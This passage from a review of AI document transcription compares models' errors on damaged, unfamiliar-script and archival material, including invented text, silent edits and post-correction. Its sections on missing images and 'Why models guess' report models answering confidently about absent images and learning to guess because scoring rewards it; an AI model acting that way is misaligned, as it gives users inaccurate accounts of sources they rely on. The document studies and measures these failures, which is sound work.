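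To answer honestly, a model should copy the clear characters, copy and flag the partly hidden ones, and leave a gap for those that nobody could recognise. If the "e" in "Beautiful" is half covered and the "ti" is completely covered, the model should flag the "e" and leave a gap for the "ti". Most people would fill in "Beautiful", but the benchmark penalises a model for doing so. The rule makes more sense for numbers. When the second digit of the carbohydrate figure on a nutrition label was covered, a small Qwen model answered "54.1g", although any digit could have been there.

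The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the model's answer matches the correct one.

| Model | Clear characters | Unclear characters | Final answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.8 | 36.1 | 31.7 | 30.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.8 | 33.7 | 26.2 | 26.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.9 | 34.6 | 33.5 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after training on examples | 49.7 | 57.3 | 49.7 | 52.2 |
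| The same model after reinforcement learning as well | 55.5 | 61.3 | 57.4 | 58.1 |

GPT-4o did worse on clear characters than on unclear ones, which difficulty seeing them can't explain. The most likely explanation is that the scores also depend on sorting the characters into the required categories, an unusual task that only the trained model had practised. The trained model's 28-point lead over GPT-4o therefore probably overstates how much more honest it is. Its gain over its untrained version is unknown because the paper prints identical scores for the small Qwen model and the 72-billion-parameter one, which looks like a copying error.

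The training had two stages. The model first learned from worked examples that reasoned about which characters were visible. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, it answered each question several times, and training favoured the answers that scored above the group's average. The score was

reward = c₁ × unclear + c₂ × clear + c₃ × final

where each term is the similarity between the model's text and the correct text for that category, and the c's are fixed weights. When He and colleagues rewarded only the clear characters, the score on unclear ones was 44.2, compared with 61.3 when they rewarded all three. What the reward covers therefore matters a good deal. The training did not harm ordinary reading: on three standard tests the model scored 180, 179 and 183, against 181, 181 and 182 before.

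### Unfamiliar scripts

A model can fail to read a clear page if it has seen too little of the script. *GlotOCR Bench* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 16,375 short texts in 158 scripts, rendered in clean digital type. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite transcribed 95.3 per cent of the Latin-script texts with a character error rate of 5 per cent or less. For nine other widely used scripts, including Arabic, Cyrillic and Devanagari, the figure was 82.7 per cent. For the remaining 148 scripts it was 7.7 per cent, and no model did better on them. Those 148 include Khmer, Sinhala and Ethiopic, which tens of millions of people use.

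When the models failed, they rarely returned a blank. The table shows the share of outputs that were in the right script, in a wrong script, empty, or junk such as repeated digits, averaged over all the scripts. The last column shows the share of texts in the 148 rarer scripts that the model got right or nearly right.

| Model | Right script | Wrong script | Empty | Debris | Rarer scripts read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
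| dots.ocr | 15.8% | 38.3% | 42.1% | 3.8% | 7.7% |
| dots.mocr | 16.1% | 50.2% | 16.3% | 17.4% | 7.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22.6% | 70.2% | 0.5% | 6.7% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.6% | 72.1% | 0.9% | 9.4% | 1.6% |
| olmOCR-2 | 14.4% | 81.7% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.3% |
| Average of 14 models | 12.5% | 68.4% | 6.0% | 13.1% | 2.3% |

When models used the wrong script, it was often a better-known relative of the right one. They wrote Coptic as Greek, Syriac as Arabic, and Newa, a script of Nepal, as Devanagari. Other substitutions had no such connection. For example, models almost always wrote Ogham, the early Irish script of notches along a line, in Latin letters. Anyone who knows the scripts will notice these errors at once, but a cataloguer who can read neither Newa nor Devanagari may not, and the output is fluent enough to end up in a search index or a translation.

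Kargaran and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the language, the script and the exact set of characters in each image. This raised accuracy by only 0.7 points on average and made no difference for 125 of 149 scripts. Accuracy rose by over 20 points for Chinese characters, where the list ruled out thousands of common alternatives to a rare one. For most of the other scripts, the model could not recognise the characters even with the list.

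Some models can return a blank instead of guessing. The small open model dots.ocr left 42 per cent of its outputs blank, yet it read as many of the rarer texts as Gemini did. Its successor, dots.mocr, read no more of them but returned far fewer blanks and more text in the wrong script, so a newer version isn't always more cautious. The prompt may partly explain why blanks were generally rare. It asked for the transcription with no commentary or explanation, so a model that followed it strictly could return a blank but not a note that the script was unfamiliar.

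### A Hebrew manuscript and a Dutch letter

In 2026, Source Library, a project that uses Gemini to transcribe and translate more than 17,000 old books, found an extreme case in a Hebrew manuscript of the *Key of Solomon*, a book of magic. For one page, Gemini 3 Flash produced about 590 characters, while the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite produced 15,957. Flash-Lite's text began with instructions for making a ring engraved with divine names, then repeated a phrase about a great secret hidden from the wise of heart until it filled the output. Three runs gave identical text, so comparing them would not have exposed the problem.

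A larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did not help. It wrote 10,165 characters for the same page. The difference was that Flash, by default, reasons step by step before answering, and the other two models had not. With reasoning switched on, Flash-Lite's output fell to 573 characters, and Pro's fell to between 566 and 1,009 depending on the settings.

Source Library's evidence does not establish its claim that reasoning is the cure. It had no correct transcription of the page, and the short readings contradict each other, so at most one can be right. In one of its three differing runs, Flash described a silver disc, weighing five gold coins, to hang around the neck. Pro with reasoning described a clay vessel, a copper seal and a piece of lead to tie to a sick person's arm. Reasoning stopped the runaway text, but the shorter output may also be wrong, and its believable length would make the error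 harder to notice.

The project also concludes that handwriting, rather than Hebrew, sets off the runaway text, but the evidence is mixed. Pro wrote a normal amount for a page from a Hebrew book printed in 1651, but Flash-Lite wrote 4,502 characters for the same page, where Flash wrote 619. Pro's best result on printed text was for a famous passage from the Passover Haggadah, which a model could write from memory. In a separate trial, the project cut the tokens that Flash received for the manuscript image from 1,124 to 298, and Flash then wrote 122 characters in Mandaic, a different script.

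An invented transcription can also be short and inconspicuous. In *CHURRO*, Semnani, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave an eighteenth-century Dutch letter to Qwen 2.5 VL, a model with 3 billion parameters. The model recognised that the page was a letter but could not read it, and wrote text such as "Dit is een brief" (Dutch for "This is a letter"), which correctly describes the page but does not transcribe it. The researchers found major inventions of this kind in 36 per cent of a sample of 50 outputs.

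After being trained on about 97,000 historical pages with human transcriptions, the model produced no major inventions in 50 outputs, though a sample of that size can't rule out a true rate of up to about 6 per cent. On handwriting, its text matched the correct transcription by 70.1 per cent, up from 42.9 per cent before training. It still got many letters wrong, but these errors now came from misreading the page.

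### Images that never arrived

Sometimes the model receives no source, because an upload fails or a program sends the instruction without its attachment. OpenAI tests how its models handle missing images with CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. It removes every image and counts how often the model answers anyway. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, did so 87 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-5 with reasoning.

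The company had trained GPT-5 for this situation by giving it tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, including requests with important content removed, and rewarding it for reporting that it could not do them. The test closely resembles that training, so the 9 per cent figure may not apply to less obvious gaps, such as a scan with its bottom third missing.

The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published for GPT-5.2 that December, splits the questions by how strictly they prescribe the form of the answer:

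| Prompt | GPT-5.1 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, such as "Only output an integer" | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient | 34.1% | 54% |

OpenAI says that GPT-5.2 prioritised following the format over declining to answer. This explains the gap between the two kinds of prompt, but not the rise from 34 to 54 per cent where the format was lenient. Over the same period, the rate of deceptive answers in real use fell from 7.7 to 1.6 per cent, so a model can become more honest on average but less honest about missing images. OpenAI has since released several models.

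These questions were about charts, so the percentages are not rates for transcription. But a typical transcription prompt, "return only the text of the page", is also a strict output requirement. A user who processes thousands of files can reduce the risk by specifying what the model should return if the page is missing or unreadable, and by having a program check that every request includes its image.

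### Speech during silence

Speech recognisers that work like language models, such as OpenAI's Whisper (2022), have the same weakness. During a pause there is no speech to transcribe, but the model can still write the words that would usually come next.

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, tested Whisper on 13,140 short clips of people talking, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. In spring 2023, about 1 per cent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. The rate was 1.7 per cent for speakers with aphasia and 1.2 per cent for the others. Clips with a larger share of silence or other non-speech sound were more likely to contain inventions, which may help explain the difference, since people with aphasia tend to pause more. The researchers judged 38 per cent of the inventions harmful, for example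 because they added violence or made false claims about people.

If each clip lasted ten seconds, a rate of 1 per cent would mean three or four invented passages in an hour of recording. The true rate may have been higher, because the researchers looked for inventions by comparing repeated runs and would have missed any that came out the same every time, as happened on the Hebrew page.

*Calm-Whisper* (2025) located part of the cause in a later version, Whisper large-v3. The part of the model that produces the text has 20 attention heads, components that determine which earlier information affects the next token. Three of them accounted for more than three quarters of the text the model invented for recordings of city noise. Retraining only those three on recordings without speech cut such inventions by over 80 per cent and raised the WER on ordinary speech by less than 0.1 points. Noise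 without speech is an easier case than a pause in an interview, where the surrounding words suggest a continuation.

### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models guess because most tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average. Guessing therefore scores at least as well as admitting ignorance, so developers who train and select models for high scores end up with models that guess. OpenAI says a model can similarly learn to be overconfident during training, because its successful attempts earn a high reward even when its reasoning was uncertain.

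Character error rate (CER) can penalise a model more for admitting that it cannot read a word than for guessing wrong. Suppose a stain hides the word "Vetos". A model that guesses "Votes" makes two character errors. Leaving a blank counts as five errors, and writing "[illegible]" counts as ten because the scorer also counts the extra characters. Word error rate (WER) counts one error in all three cases. *GlotOCR Bench* caps CER at 100 per cent, so a model that returns nothing scores no better than one that returns a line in the wrong script.

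Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only if p, the probability that the guess is right, is greater than t. With a threshold of 90 per cent, a mistake loses nine points, and a model that is 95 per cent confident in "Mac" should still write it. At 99 per cent, a mistake loses 99 points, and the model should mark the name as doubtful. A search index could use the lower threshold and a scholarly edition the higher one. The scheme works only if the model's confidence is realistic, and a model whose prior comes from the wrong population may be right less often than its 95 per cent confidence implies.

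Results from training partly support the argument. A model trained with KIE-HVQA's reward for leaving gaps left them more accurately, and o3's successor answered far fewer questions about missing images after OpenAI rewarded it for admitting failure. But GPT-5.2 shows that another goal, in this case following a format, can easily undo the effect.

But incentives can't be the whole cause, because Whisper learned by imitating existing transcripts, with no reward for guessing on tests, and still invented sentences. Kalai and colleagues hold that ordinary training on text already produces some errors, and that scoring explains why they persist. Their theory explains the runaway Hebrew text less well, since writing 16,000 characters for a page of about 590 would score very badly under an uncapped CER. Semnani and colleagues also got rid of most inventions through ordinary training on historical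 pages, without a special reward for admitting ignorance. When an expert can read the writing, teaching the model to read it may do more good than teaching it to abstain. Readers will only know that the ink is gone if the transcription marks the gap.

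## Errors found in transcriptions of real documents

Artificial tests can isolate the cause of an error, but only a comparison of a model's output with a real document shows what goes wrong in ordinary work and how much harm it does. Archivists, historians and computer scientists made such comparisons repeatedly between 2024 and 2026, on material ranging from a modern PDF to medieval court rolls.

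### Silent edits in a modern report

In 2026 the DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* compared nine conversion tools on one clean document, the 317-page final report of the inquiry into the April 2020 mass shooting in Nova Scotia. The consortium, which works on braille and other reading formats for people who can't use ordinary print, wanted to know whether AI tools could convert a long PDF without changing its wording. The testers matched each paragraph of at least 100 characters with its counterpart in the output, about 70,000 words in all, and checked the differences against the page by eye.

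The testers first found that their reference text contained errors. They had assumed that the PDF's embedded text layer, which screen readers read aloud, was correct. Gemini 3.5 Flash differed from it in 3.34 per cent of words, but about 478 of the differences were words that the text layer had split with a stray hyphen, such as "estab-lished", and about 175 were wrong capitals, such as "COvID-19". Gemini had transcribed these correctly from the page image. DAISY attributes the overwhelming majority of the differences to the text layer, though the faults it lists add up to only about 660 of roughly 2,340 differences (3.34 per cent of 70,000 words). Either way, an error rate measured against an existing digital text may partly reflect errors in that text.

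Gemini made four real changes in 317 pages, or about one every 80 pages. It corrected two slips in the original, changing "theme" to "them" in "enable theme to provide" and "came" to "come" in "would came back". It also respelled Mi'kmag'ki, a name for the homeland of the Mi'kmaq people, and changed the surname Mae to "Mac", the same substitution as in the invented example earlier. An ordinary proofreader would be unlikely to notice the two corrections because they read better than the original.

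The first prompt covered layout in detail but never told the model to copy exactly. DAISY added a rule to transcribe "character for character", even where the text was clearly wrong, and ran the conversion five times. One run had no changes, three had one and one had two. The surname was right every time. The drop from four changes to an average of one is a bigger improvement than a similar instruction produced in FaithC4, but the numbers are small and DAISY reports only one run with the original prompt.

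DAISY lists five changes that remained under the stricter prompt. Two of them altered Mi'kmaw place names, which contradicts its conclusion that the prompt left all names, places and facts intact. One of the two changed "We'kopekwitk" to "We'rekopekwitk", which was not a plausible correction.

The other tools that read the page image made these errors:

| Tool | Type | Genuine errors per run | Example |
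|---|---|---|---|
| ABBYY FineReader 14 | Traditional OCR | 7, or 1 with French switched on | Utøya → Utoya |
| PaddleOCR-VL 1.5 | OCR-specialised VLM | 8 to 12 | disserved → dissolved |
| Marker | Pipeline of neural networks | 7 rewrites, plus misreadings in some runs | denturist → dentist |
| Mistral OCR | Language-model OCR service | 3 to 5 wrong place names, plus 4 other changes | Portapique → Portuguese |
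| Equalify Reflow | Text extraction, then editing by Claude | About 260 changed quotation marks and one corrected typo, plus 0 to 3 paraphrases | Highway 4 → Highway 2 |

Marker made the same seven rewrites in all seven runs, at every price setting. One changed "denturist", a person who makes and fits dentures, to "dentist", a different profession. Mistral changed Portapique, the community where the attack began, to "Portuguese" in all five of its runs. Rerunning either tool would not have exposed these errors, because they recurred every time.

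Reflow's paraphrases, by contrast, changed from run to run. In one, a woman who "had been reading about the shootings" was instead "hearing" about them. Another replaced a dash with the verb "frames". In Reflow's last main step, Claude edits each page against its image, which may explain why Reflow paraphrased more than tools that only transcribe.

DAISY's method probably undercounted some kinds of error. It left out tables, where a wrong figure is hardest to spot from context. It also compared only paragraphs that had a counterpart in the output, so dropping a whole paragraph would not have lowered a tool's score.

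### Changes of meaning in old print

Eighteenth-century books are harder to transcribe because of their worn type and unsettled spelling. In *Error Patterns in Historical OCR*, Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues (2026) compared TrOCR, a Microsoft model built only to read lines of text, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose VLM. They trained both on about 195,000 images of single lines. About 130,000 of these came from real eighteenth-century books, and the rest were synthetic lines in period-style typefaces. On about 10,000 lines from books not used in training, Qwen had a CER of 0.60 per cent and a WER of 2.5 per cent, compared with 1.05 and 3.9 per cent for TrOCR.

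Some of Qwen's remaining errors changed the meaning completely, such as "merely enforced" for "rigorously enforced" and "Gentleman of the Britains" for "Groans of the Britains". It also modernised the spellings "Antient" and "imploy". A few errors probably arose partly because each model saw only one line at a time. One line began with "tarded", evidently the end of "retarded", and Qwen replaced it with "seemed".

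TrOCR usually stayed closer to the shapes on the page, and its errors were often easier to see. For example, it turned "lords of, see Lords" into "jects of, see hards". But it also wrote "incapable" for "inequality", which a reader could easily miss.

Vesalainen and colleagues don't say how many of each model's errors changed the meaning. They report that many of both models' errors were real words, and that the overall proportion of such errors did not clearly differ between the two. TrOCR got nearly 1.6 times as many words wrong, so Qwen would have produced more real-word errors in total only if they made up a share of its errors nearly 1.6 times as large as TrOCR's. Qwen therefore probably made fewer hidden errors. Vesalainen and colleagues think that its lower error total may outweigh the risk of silent changes even in demanding editorial work, provided that editors know what to look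 for.

TrOCR also has a language prior, since it too writes its output one token at a time. In *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained TrOCR and an older type of recogniser, which used only a simple model of word pairs, on court records in heavily abbreviated Latin. TrOCR got fewer words wrong, 16.3 per cent against 17.8, but more characters, 6.9 per cent against 6.0. When it failed, it often wrote a real Latin word that had nothing to do with the case.

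The medievalists on the team rank errors by how much they mislead. A misspelling that readers can still understand does little harm. A meaningless word, such as "tonmunti", which the older recogniser wrote for "commune", prompts readers to check the manuscript. They consider a plausible substitution the most dangerous error.

### Names in a dictatorship archive

The Berrutti Archive holds more than three million microfilmed pages, most from Uruguayan government agencies under the military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. Researchers use such archives to identify victims and reconstruct what the state did, so a wrong name can do harm. *When Low CER is Not Enough*, the study in which Qwen 3.6 corrected "avejas" but kept "permamentes", tested 17 open models on 175 typewritten pages from this archive. For privacy reasons, it used only software that can run on a researcher's own computer. If a model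 accepted free-form instructions, the prompt told it not to correct or invent anything and to mark unreadable text.

The best median CER was 1.72 per cent, from Qwen 3.6 with step-by-step reasoning, but the model's mean was 11.17 per cent because it transcribed a few pages very badly. If nine pages in ten had a CER of 1.72 per cent, for example, the tenth would need a CER of about 96 per cent to produce that mean. A trial on a handful of pages could easily miss the badly transcribed ones.

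The researchers describe four recurrent failures. Some models skipped parts of the page. Some repeated the same characters over and over, often when they reached a long row of dots. Some corrected spelling, and some added text that was not there. Given an unreadable patch of microfilm, several models wrote plausible words instead of the marker for illegible text. Different models wrote different words, which suggests that the words came from their language priors. In lists of names, VLMs added people who were not on the page, even where the typing was clear.

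The fourth failure was substitution, in which models replaced the name of a person or country with a different one but left the rest of the sentence intact. The original was legible in most of these cases. The paper gives examples of these errors but no counts, so it doesn't show how common they are.

Mariño, Belzarena and colleagues followed up their first study with *Entity-Aware Evaluation of OCR Systems for Historical Document Transcription* (2026), in which they marked 5,209 names, dates, places, organisations and identifiers on the 175 pages and checked how many appeared exactly in each output. The table combines their figures for people and identifiers with the error rates from that first study.

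| System | Type | Median CER | Mean CER | People's names exact | Identifiers exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, reasoning | General-purpose VLM | 1.7% | 11.2% | 59% | 58% |
| Qwen 3.6 | General-purpose VLM | 2.0% | 9.2% | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma 4 | General-purpose VLM | 3.3% | 10.1% | 41% | 47% |
| Surya-OCR | OCR-specialised VLM | 4.0% | 8.9% | 53% | 68% |
| Chandra-OCR 2 | OCR-specialised VLM | 4.4% | 13.2% | 59% | 59% |
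| DocTR | Traditional OCR | 5.7% | 10.2% | 53% | 70% |
| Tesseract | Traditional OCR | 11.9% | 20.9% | 44% | 35% |

Gemma 4's median character error rate was less than a third of Tesseract's, but Gemma 4 got fewer people's names exactly right. Reasoning slightly improved Qwen 3.6's median but lowered its score on names by 26 points. Its worst pages probably included long lists, since the number of marked items ranges from 2 to 375 a page, and one failure on a crowded page loses many names at once.

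Exact matching is a demanding test because a missing accent counts as a failure. Allowing up to two wrong characters moved DocTR from thirteenth place to fourth, and many of its errors involved accented vowels and the letter ñ. Someone looking for "García" will probably recognise "Garcia", but won't find the person if the model has written a different name.

Places and dates were generally easier to transcribe than people's names and identifiers. Chandra-OCR 2 copied 91 per cent of places exactly but only 59 per cent of people's names. A strong language prior would produce this gap, since a country or city is much easier to predict than an individual's surname or file number. DocTR, which relies less on prediction, beat every VLM except Qwen 3.6 on identifiers.

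The ranking may differ in other collections. American University cites a test in which two historians used a customised GPT-4o to transcribe a plantation's tourist register from the 1930s. The model misread 12 per cent of dates, 27 per cent of names and 36 per cent of places. Visitors' home towns are presumably more varied than the places in government reports, which would make them harder to predict.

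### Missing text

An omission can remove the passage a researcher is looking for. In *Can Multi-Modal LLMs Transcribe Historic Documents?*, Brumfield (2024) tried GPT-4o and Transkribus on a heavily corrected draft from Virginia's revolutionary conventions. The draft accuses the royal governor, Lord Dunmore, of threatening to "Emancipate our Slaves". Documents like it matter in the debate over whether American colonists rebelled partly to protect slavery.

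GPT-4o produced readable prose but left out any mention of Dunmore, slaves or emancipation. It also wrote "devour" for "destroy" and lost the writer's change from "his Majesty's" ships to "the King's". Transkribus also missed Dunmore's name, which was very faint, and turned the passage about slavery into "Emaneepate oellaves". A keyword search would have failed on either version. But anyone skimming the Transkribus text would see that it needed correcting and might guess the subject, while the GPT-4o text looked finished, a plausibility Brumfield calls "treacherous".

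This was a single page and a model from 2024, but omission was still the typical error in Sanjurjo's 2026 account of the Havana prison registers. The twelve volumes list thousands of prisoners, with each one's age, legal status, alleged offence and fate. Few other records survive for many of them. If the model skips a marginal note that a man died, a database built from the transcription will show him as still in prison. If it skips a second offence, the database will list a repeat offender as a first offender, and neither entry will look incomplete. Sanjurjo bases the claim that omissions outnumber inventions on a year of close reading and gives no count.

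### Invented text in handwritten records

By December 2025 the transcription company FromThePage, for which Brumfield wrote the 2024 warning, had added Gemini 3 to its platform. Its *How Do You Know Whether AI Is "Good Enough"?* (2025) told archives that "Gemini doesn't make things up", citing the company's own early results and Humphries's tests. It also noted that many differences from human transcriptions were differences in convention, such as how to show a crossed-out word.

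Humphries's evidence is strong, but it covers only English handwriting from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it's a Bitter Lesson* reports no invented text in ten runs over 50 pages. About 61 per cent of Gemini 3 Pro's errors replaced what was on the page with something more probable, mostly in capitals, punctuation and spelling. Another 6 per cent were wrong names and numbers. If that share applies to the strict count of roughly 440 errors in 10,000 words, about 26 were wrong names or numbers, or one every two pages.

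Humphries later wrote, in *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly*, that none of the transcriptions had errors that would change the meaning. That depends on what counts as meaning, because the same post lists misread dates and numbers among the errors, and a wrong year would matter to most historians. The same model wrote "Votes" for "Vetos" in the Taylor-Fillmore trial, so its errors on other letters of the period are not always harmless.

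On harder documents, Gemini 3 Pro does invent text. Zhang and colleagues gave it 20 cases from the medieval court rolls. In nine it added lines that were not in the manuscript, and in two it returned nothing. Only three of the remaining nine had a word error rate below 30 per cent. The prompt told the model to take its best guess instead of marking doubtful words, but the invented lines went well beyond guesses at individual words.

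Other models invented text in much easier documents. In *Comparing AI Models for Document Transcription*, staff at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln gave three chatbots a tree-planting form from 1941 in late 2025, with the instruction "Transcribe this". The name on the form was Percy Trieglaff, or something close to it. Gemini 3 wrote "Percy Brieglaff", Claude wrote "Charles Darby Jeffry" and Microsoft's Copilot wrote "Conservation Camp Forestry". Under remarks, someone had noted that the ground preparation was good and the rows were straight. Gemini appeared to copy this correctly, but Claude described a crew digging holes ahead of the planters, and Copilot wrote favorably about the soil.

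Librarians at the University of Virginia had a similar experience in January 2026, when they tried four chatbots on 15 difficult items from their collections. Minturn (2026), in *Gamechanger*, reports that they rated Gemini best and Copilot worst. Copilot got every name wrong in the daybooks of the Richmond police guard, written between 1834 and 1843. These were informal trials of products that have since changed, so the rankings are out of date. But the trials do show that a good result from one model is no evidence that another will transcribe the same page well.

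### Why error rates miss changes of meaning

In CER and WER, an edit that changes a fact costs no more than one that changes a comma. Here is what four errors would add to the rates on an invented page of 1,800 characters and 300 words:

| Error | Added CER, points | Added WER, points |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong digit in a year | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| "Votes" for "Vetos" | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Ten missing commas | 0.56 | 3.33 |
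| A missing note of 40 characters and seven words | 2.22 | 2.33 |

The missing commas raise the error rates ten times as much as the wrong year does. In a real example, Equalify Reflow's conversion of the Nova Scotia report, the 260 or so altered quotation marks would raise CER about 260 times as much as the change from Highway 4 to Highway 2, although some readers would not mind the quotation marks.

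Humphries's modified count ignores punctuation and capitals, which removes part of this distortion, but it still gives an error in the year no more weight than a misspelt "the". An omission affects the score more, but scoring requires an existing correct transcription for comparison, and in everyday use there is none. A project can therefore learn its own error rate only by checking a sample of pages.

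Mariño and colleagues scored names, dates and identifiers separately, which comes closer to what most users need. As they acknowledge, their measure counts how many of the real names a model preserves but does not penalise it for adding false ones. A transcription with every real name and ten invented ones would therefore get full marks.

### How traditional OCR compares

Traditional OCR seldom rewrites a sentence, but it makes far more errors than VLMs on difficult pages. On the Uruguayan microfilm, the worst VLM had a median WER of 16.1 per cent, compared with 22.4 per cent for the best traditional program, PP-OCRv5. PP-OCRv5 copied only 33 per cent of people's names exactly, so a historian who chose it to avoid invented names would still get most names wrong.

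The advantage is less clear when the worst pages count fully. DocTR's mean CER of 10.2 per cent was lower than that of nine of the 14 VLM configurations, because it failed badly on fewer pages. On clean modern print, VLMs may transcribe the words no more accurately than conventional OCR. Once DAISY had set the right languages, ABBYY FineReader made one error in about 68,000 words and left all the report's typos as they were. Gemini's main benefit there was that it could also mark up headings and put the text in a sensible order.

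Whether a language model transcribes handwriting better than a dedicated recogniser depends on the model and the script. On Humphries's English pages, Gemini 3 Pro did far better than Transkribus without extra training, but the OpenAI model of late 2025 did slightly worse, getting 23.5 per cent of words wrong. On the medieval rolls, the older recogniser that Zhang and colleagues trained on 3,602 lines was more accurate than Gemini 3 Pro in all nine cases where Gemini returned a comparable text.

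In many archives, the realistic choice is between a flawed transcription and no transcription. About 11 million pages of medieval English legal records are online, and only a few dozen scholars can read them. A transcription with one wrong word in eight is a great help to someone trying to find the right roll, as long as they then read the roll itself.

Speed also matters for collections of this size. In the Uruguayan tests, Qwen 3.6 took 53.9 seconds a page and DocTR took 0.57. At those rates, processing the archive's three million pages on one machine would take about five years with Qwen and 20 days with DocTR.

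## Asking a model to correct a transcription

A user can give a model an existing transcription and ask it to fix the errors. Researchers call this *post-correction*. Libraries have a strong reason to try it, because they hold millions of pages that weaker OCR software processed years ago. Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues (2026) point out in *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* that most institutions can't afford to process them all again.

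A program typically splits the old transcription into pages or paragraphs and asks the model to fix the recognition errors in each one. The model rewrites the whole passage rather than marking corrections as a proofreader would, and the new version replaces the old one. In the process, it changes some words that were already correct.

A model asked to correct a transcription may receive the text without the page image, in which case it can only judge which words are likely. It needs the image to compare the transcription with the writing.

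### Correction from the text alone

Take an invented line from a printed account book:

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| On the page | Mr. Mae paid 15 dollars |
| After OCR | Mr. Ma¢ paid l5 dollars |
| After text-only correction | Mr. Mac paid 15 dollars |

A reader can spot both of the OCR program's errors, since surnames don't contain cent signs and numbers don't start with a letter. The corrector fixes the number but wrongly replaces "Ma¢" with "Mac", the more common surname, because nothing in its input shows which letter was on the page. The character error rate (CER), the usual measure, improves from 8.7 to 4.3 per cent. But the remaining error is now harder to notice, because a reader who would have checked "Ma¢" against the page has no reason to check "Mac".

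Text-only correction works best when the damaged string still identifies the word, because the model can use only that string and its language prior. If the OCR program is equally likely to turn either name into "Ma¢", the string doesn't help the model choose between them, so the choice depends entirely on the prior of 20 to 1 from the earlier example. A string such as "furr5" is easier to correct because hardly any word except "furrs" would produce it.

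The early results were poor. In an exploratory study in 2024, Boros, Ehrmann and colleagues found that many models made historical text worse. The next year, Koynov and Doan (2025), in *Opportunities and Challenges of LLMs as Post-OCR Correctors*, tried two models on four English and German collections. They told the models to fix OCR mistakes but leave historical spelling and grammar alone. The average CERs, in per cent, were:

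| Collection | Before | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English crime reports, 1834–1894 | 7.2 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Mostly German texts, 1506–1897 | 14.9 | 17.7 | 17.6 |
| English texts from a 2019 competition | 20.2 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| German texts from the same competition | 25.4 | 25.0 | 35.7 |

On the crime reports, GPT-4o mini also cut WER from 18.6 to 4.4 per cent, which would greatly improve a keyword search. Neither model made a similar improvement on the other texts. Language can't be the only reason for the difference, because the English competition texts did not improve either. They started with nearly three times as many errors as the crime reports, and much of what the OCR program had lost probably could not be recovered.

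Given one badly damaged crime report, GPT-4o mini reconstructed some of the text and left some illegible parts in place. Llama wrote two fluent sentences and introduced a "Mr. Miller", whom a historian could easily take for a witness even though he appears nowhere in the OCR text.

Training a model on corrected examples can make this worse. After training on part of the mostly German collection, GPT-4o mini raised the CER of the remaining pages from 15.7 to 37.3 per cent and invented whole paragraphs. According to Koynov and Doan, the model learned to produce text that its input did not support because the correct transcriptions in its training examples included passages that the OCR program had lost. The same kind of training helped on the crime reports, where little text was missing.

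Results are mixed in other languages too. Koynov and Doan summarise an earlier study by Kanerva and colleagues, *OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents* (2025), in which correction worked much better in English than in Finnish. GPT-4o lowered the error rate in Finnish, but too little to be worthwhile in practice.

Karamolegkou and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B correct seven systems' transcriptions of Ancient Greek and Arabic texts without giving it the images. Four of the seven Greek transcriptions improved significantly and none got significantly worse. The largest gain was for Tesseract, whose median character error rate (CER) fell by 0.9 percentage points. In Arabic, six of the seven got significantly worse, and the most accurate transcription had the largest increase in errors. It came from the Arabic version of Kraken, which had been trained on similar books. Its median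 CER was 3.1 per cent before correction, which raised it by 4.5 points. The model made 2,298 of the 3,197 lines worse and improved 185.

Part of the difference may be due to text length rather than language. The Greek transcriptions were whole pages, while the Arabic ones were single lines of about ten words, so the corrector presumably had far less context in Arabic.

Simple arithmetic shows why a good transcription is easy to spoil. If e is the first-pass error rate, f the share of errors that the corrector fixes and b the share of correct characters that it damages, then roughly

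new CER = e − f × e + b × (1 − e)

Suppose the corrector fixes half the errors. On text with a CER of 7.2 per cent, like the crime reports, it can damage up to 3.9 per cent of the correct characters before it does net harm. At a CER of 0.4 per cent, the limit is 0.2 per cent.

In a 2026 competition run by Ehrmann and colleagues, four teams corrected transcriptions of English, French and German print without seeing the images. The starting character error rates on the eight ranked test sets ranged from 0.4 to 5.7 per cent. The systems could improve the text significantly, but they repeatedly made needless changes to text that was nearly clean. The organisers wanted to measure how well people could search the text, so the scoring ignored capitals and punctuation. It therefore probably understated the harm to a faithful transcription.

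More capable correctors do better. *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.7 Max gave the largest and most consistent improvements on scanned historical newspapers. The smaller Qwen3 32B often made the text worse because it tended to add text instead of correcting the existing text. It raised the CER of Apple's OCR, for example, from 3.66 to 4.80 per cent. Model size may therefore explain some of the harm in Arabic, where the corrector had only 8 billion parameters.

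### Correction with the page image

The correction step in *Unlocking the Archives* gave much better results. Humphries and colleagues sent Claude 3.5 Sonnet each handwritten page with a draft transcription from Transkribus, and told it to keep the original spelling and punctuation and to take particular care with digits.

| Transcription | Strict CER | Strict WER |
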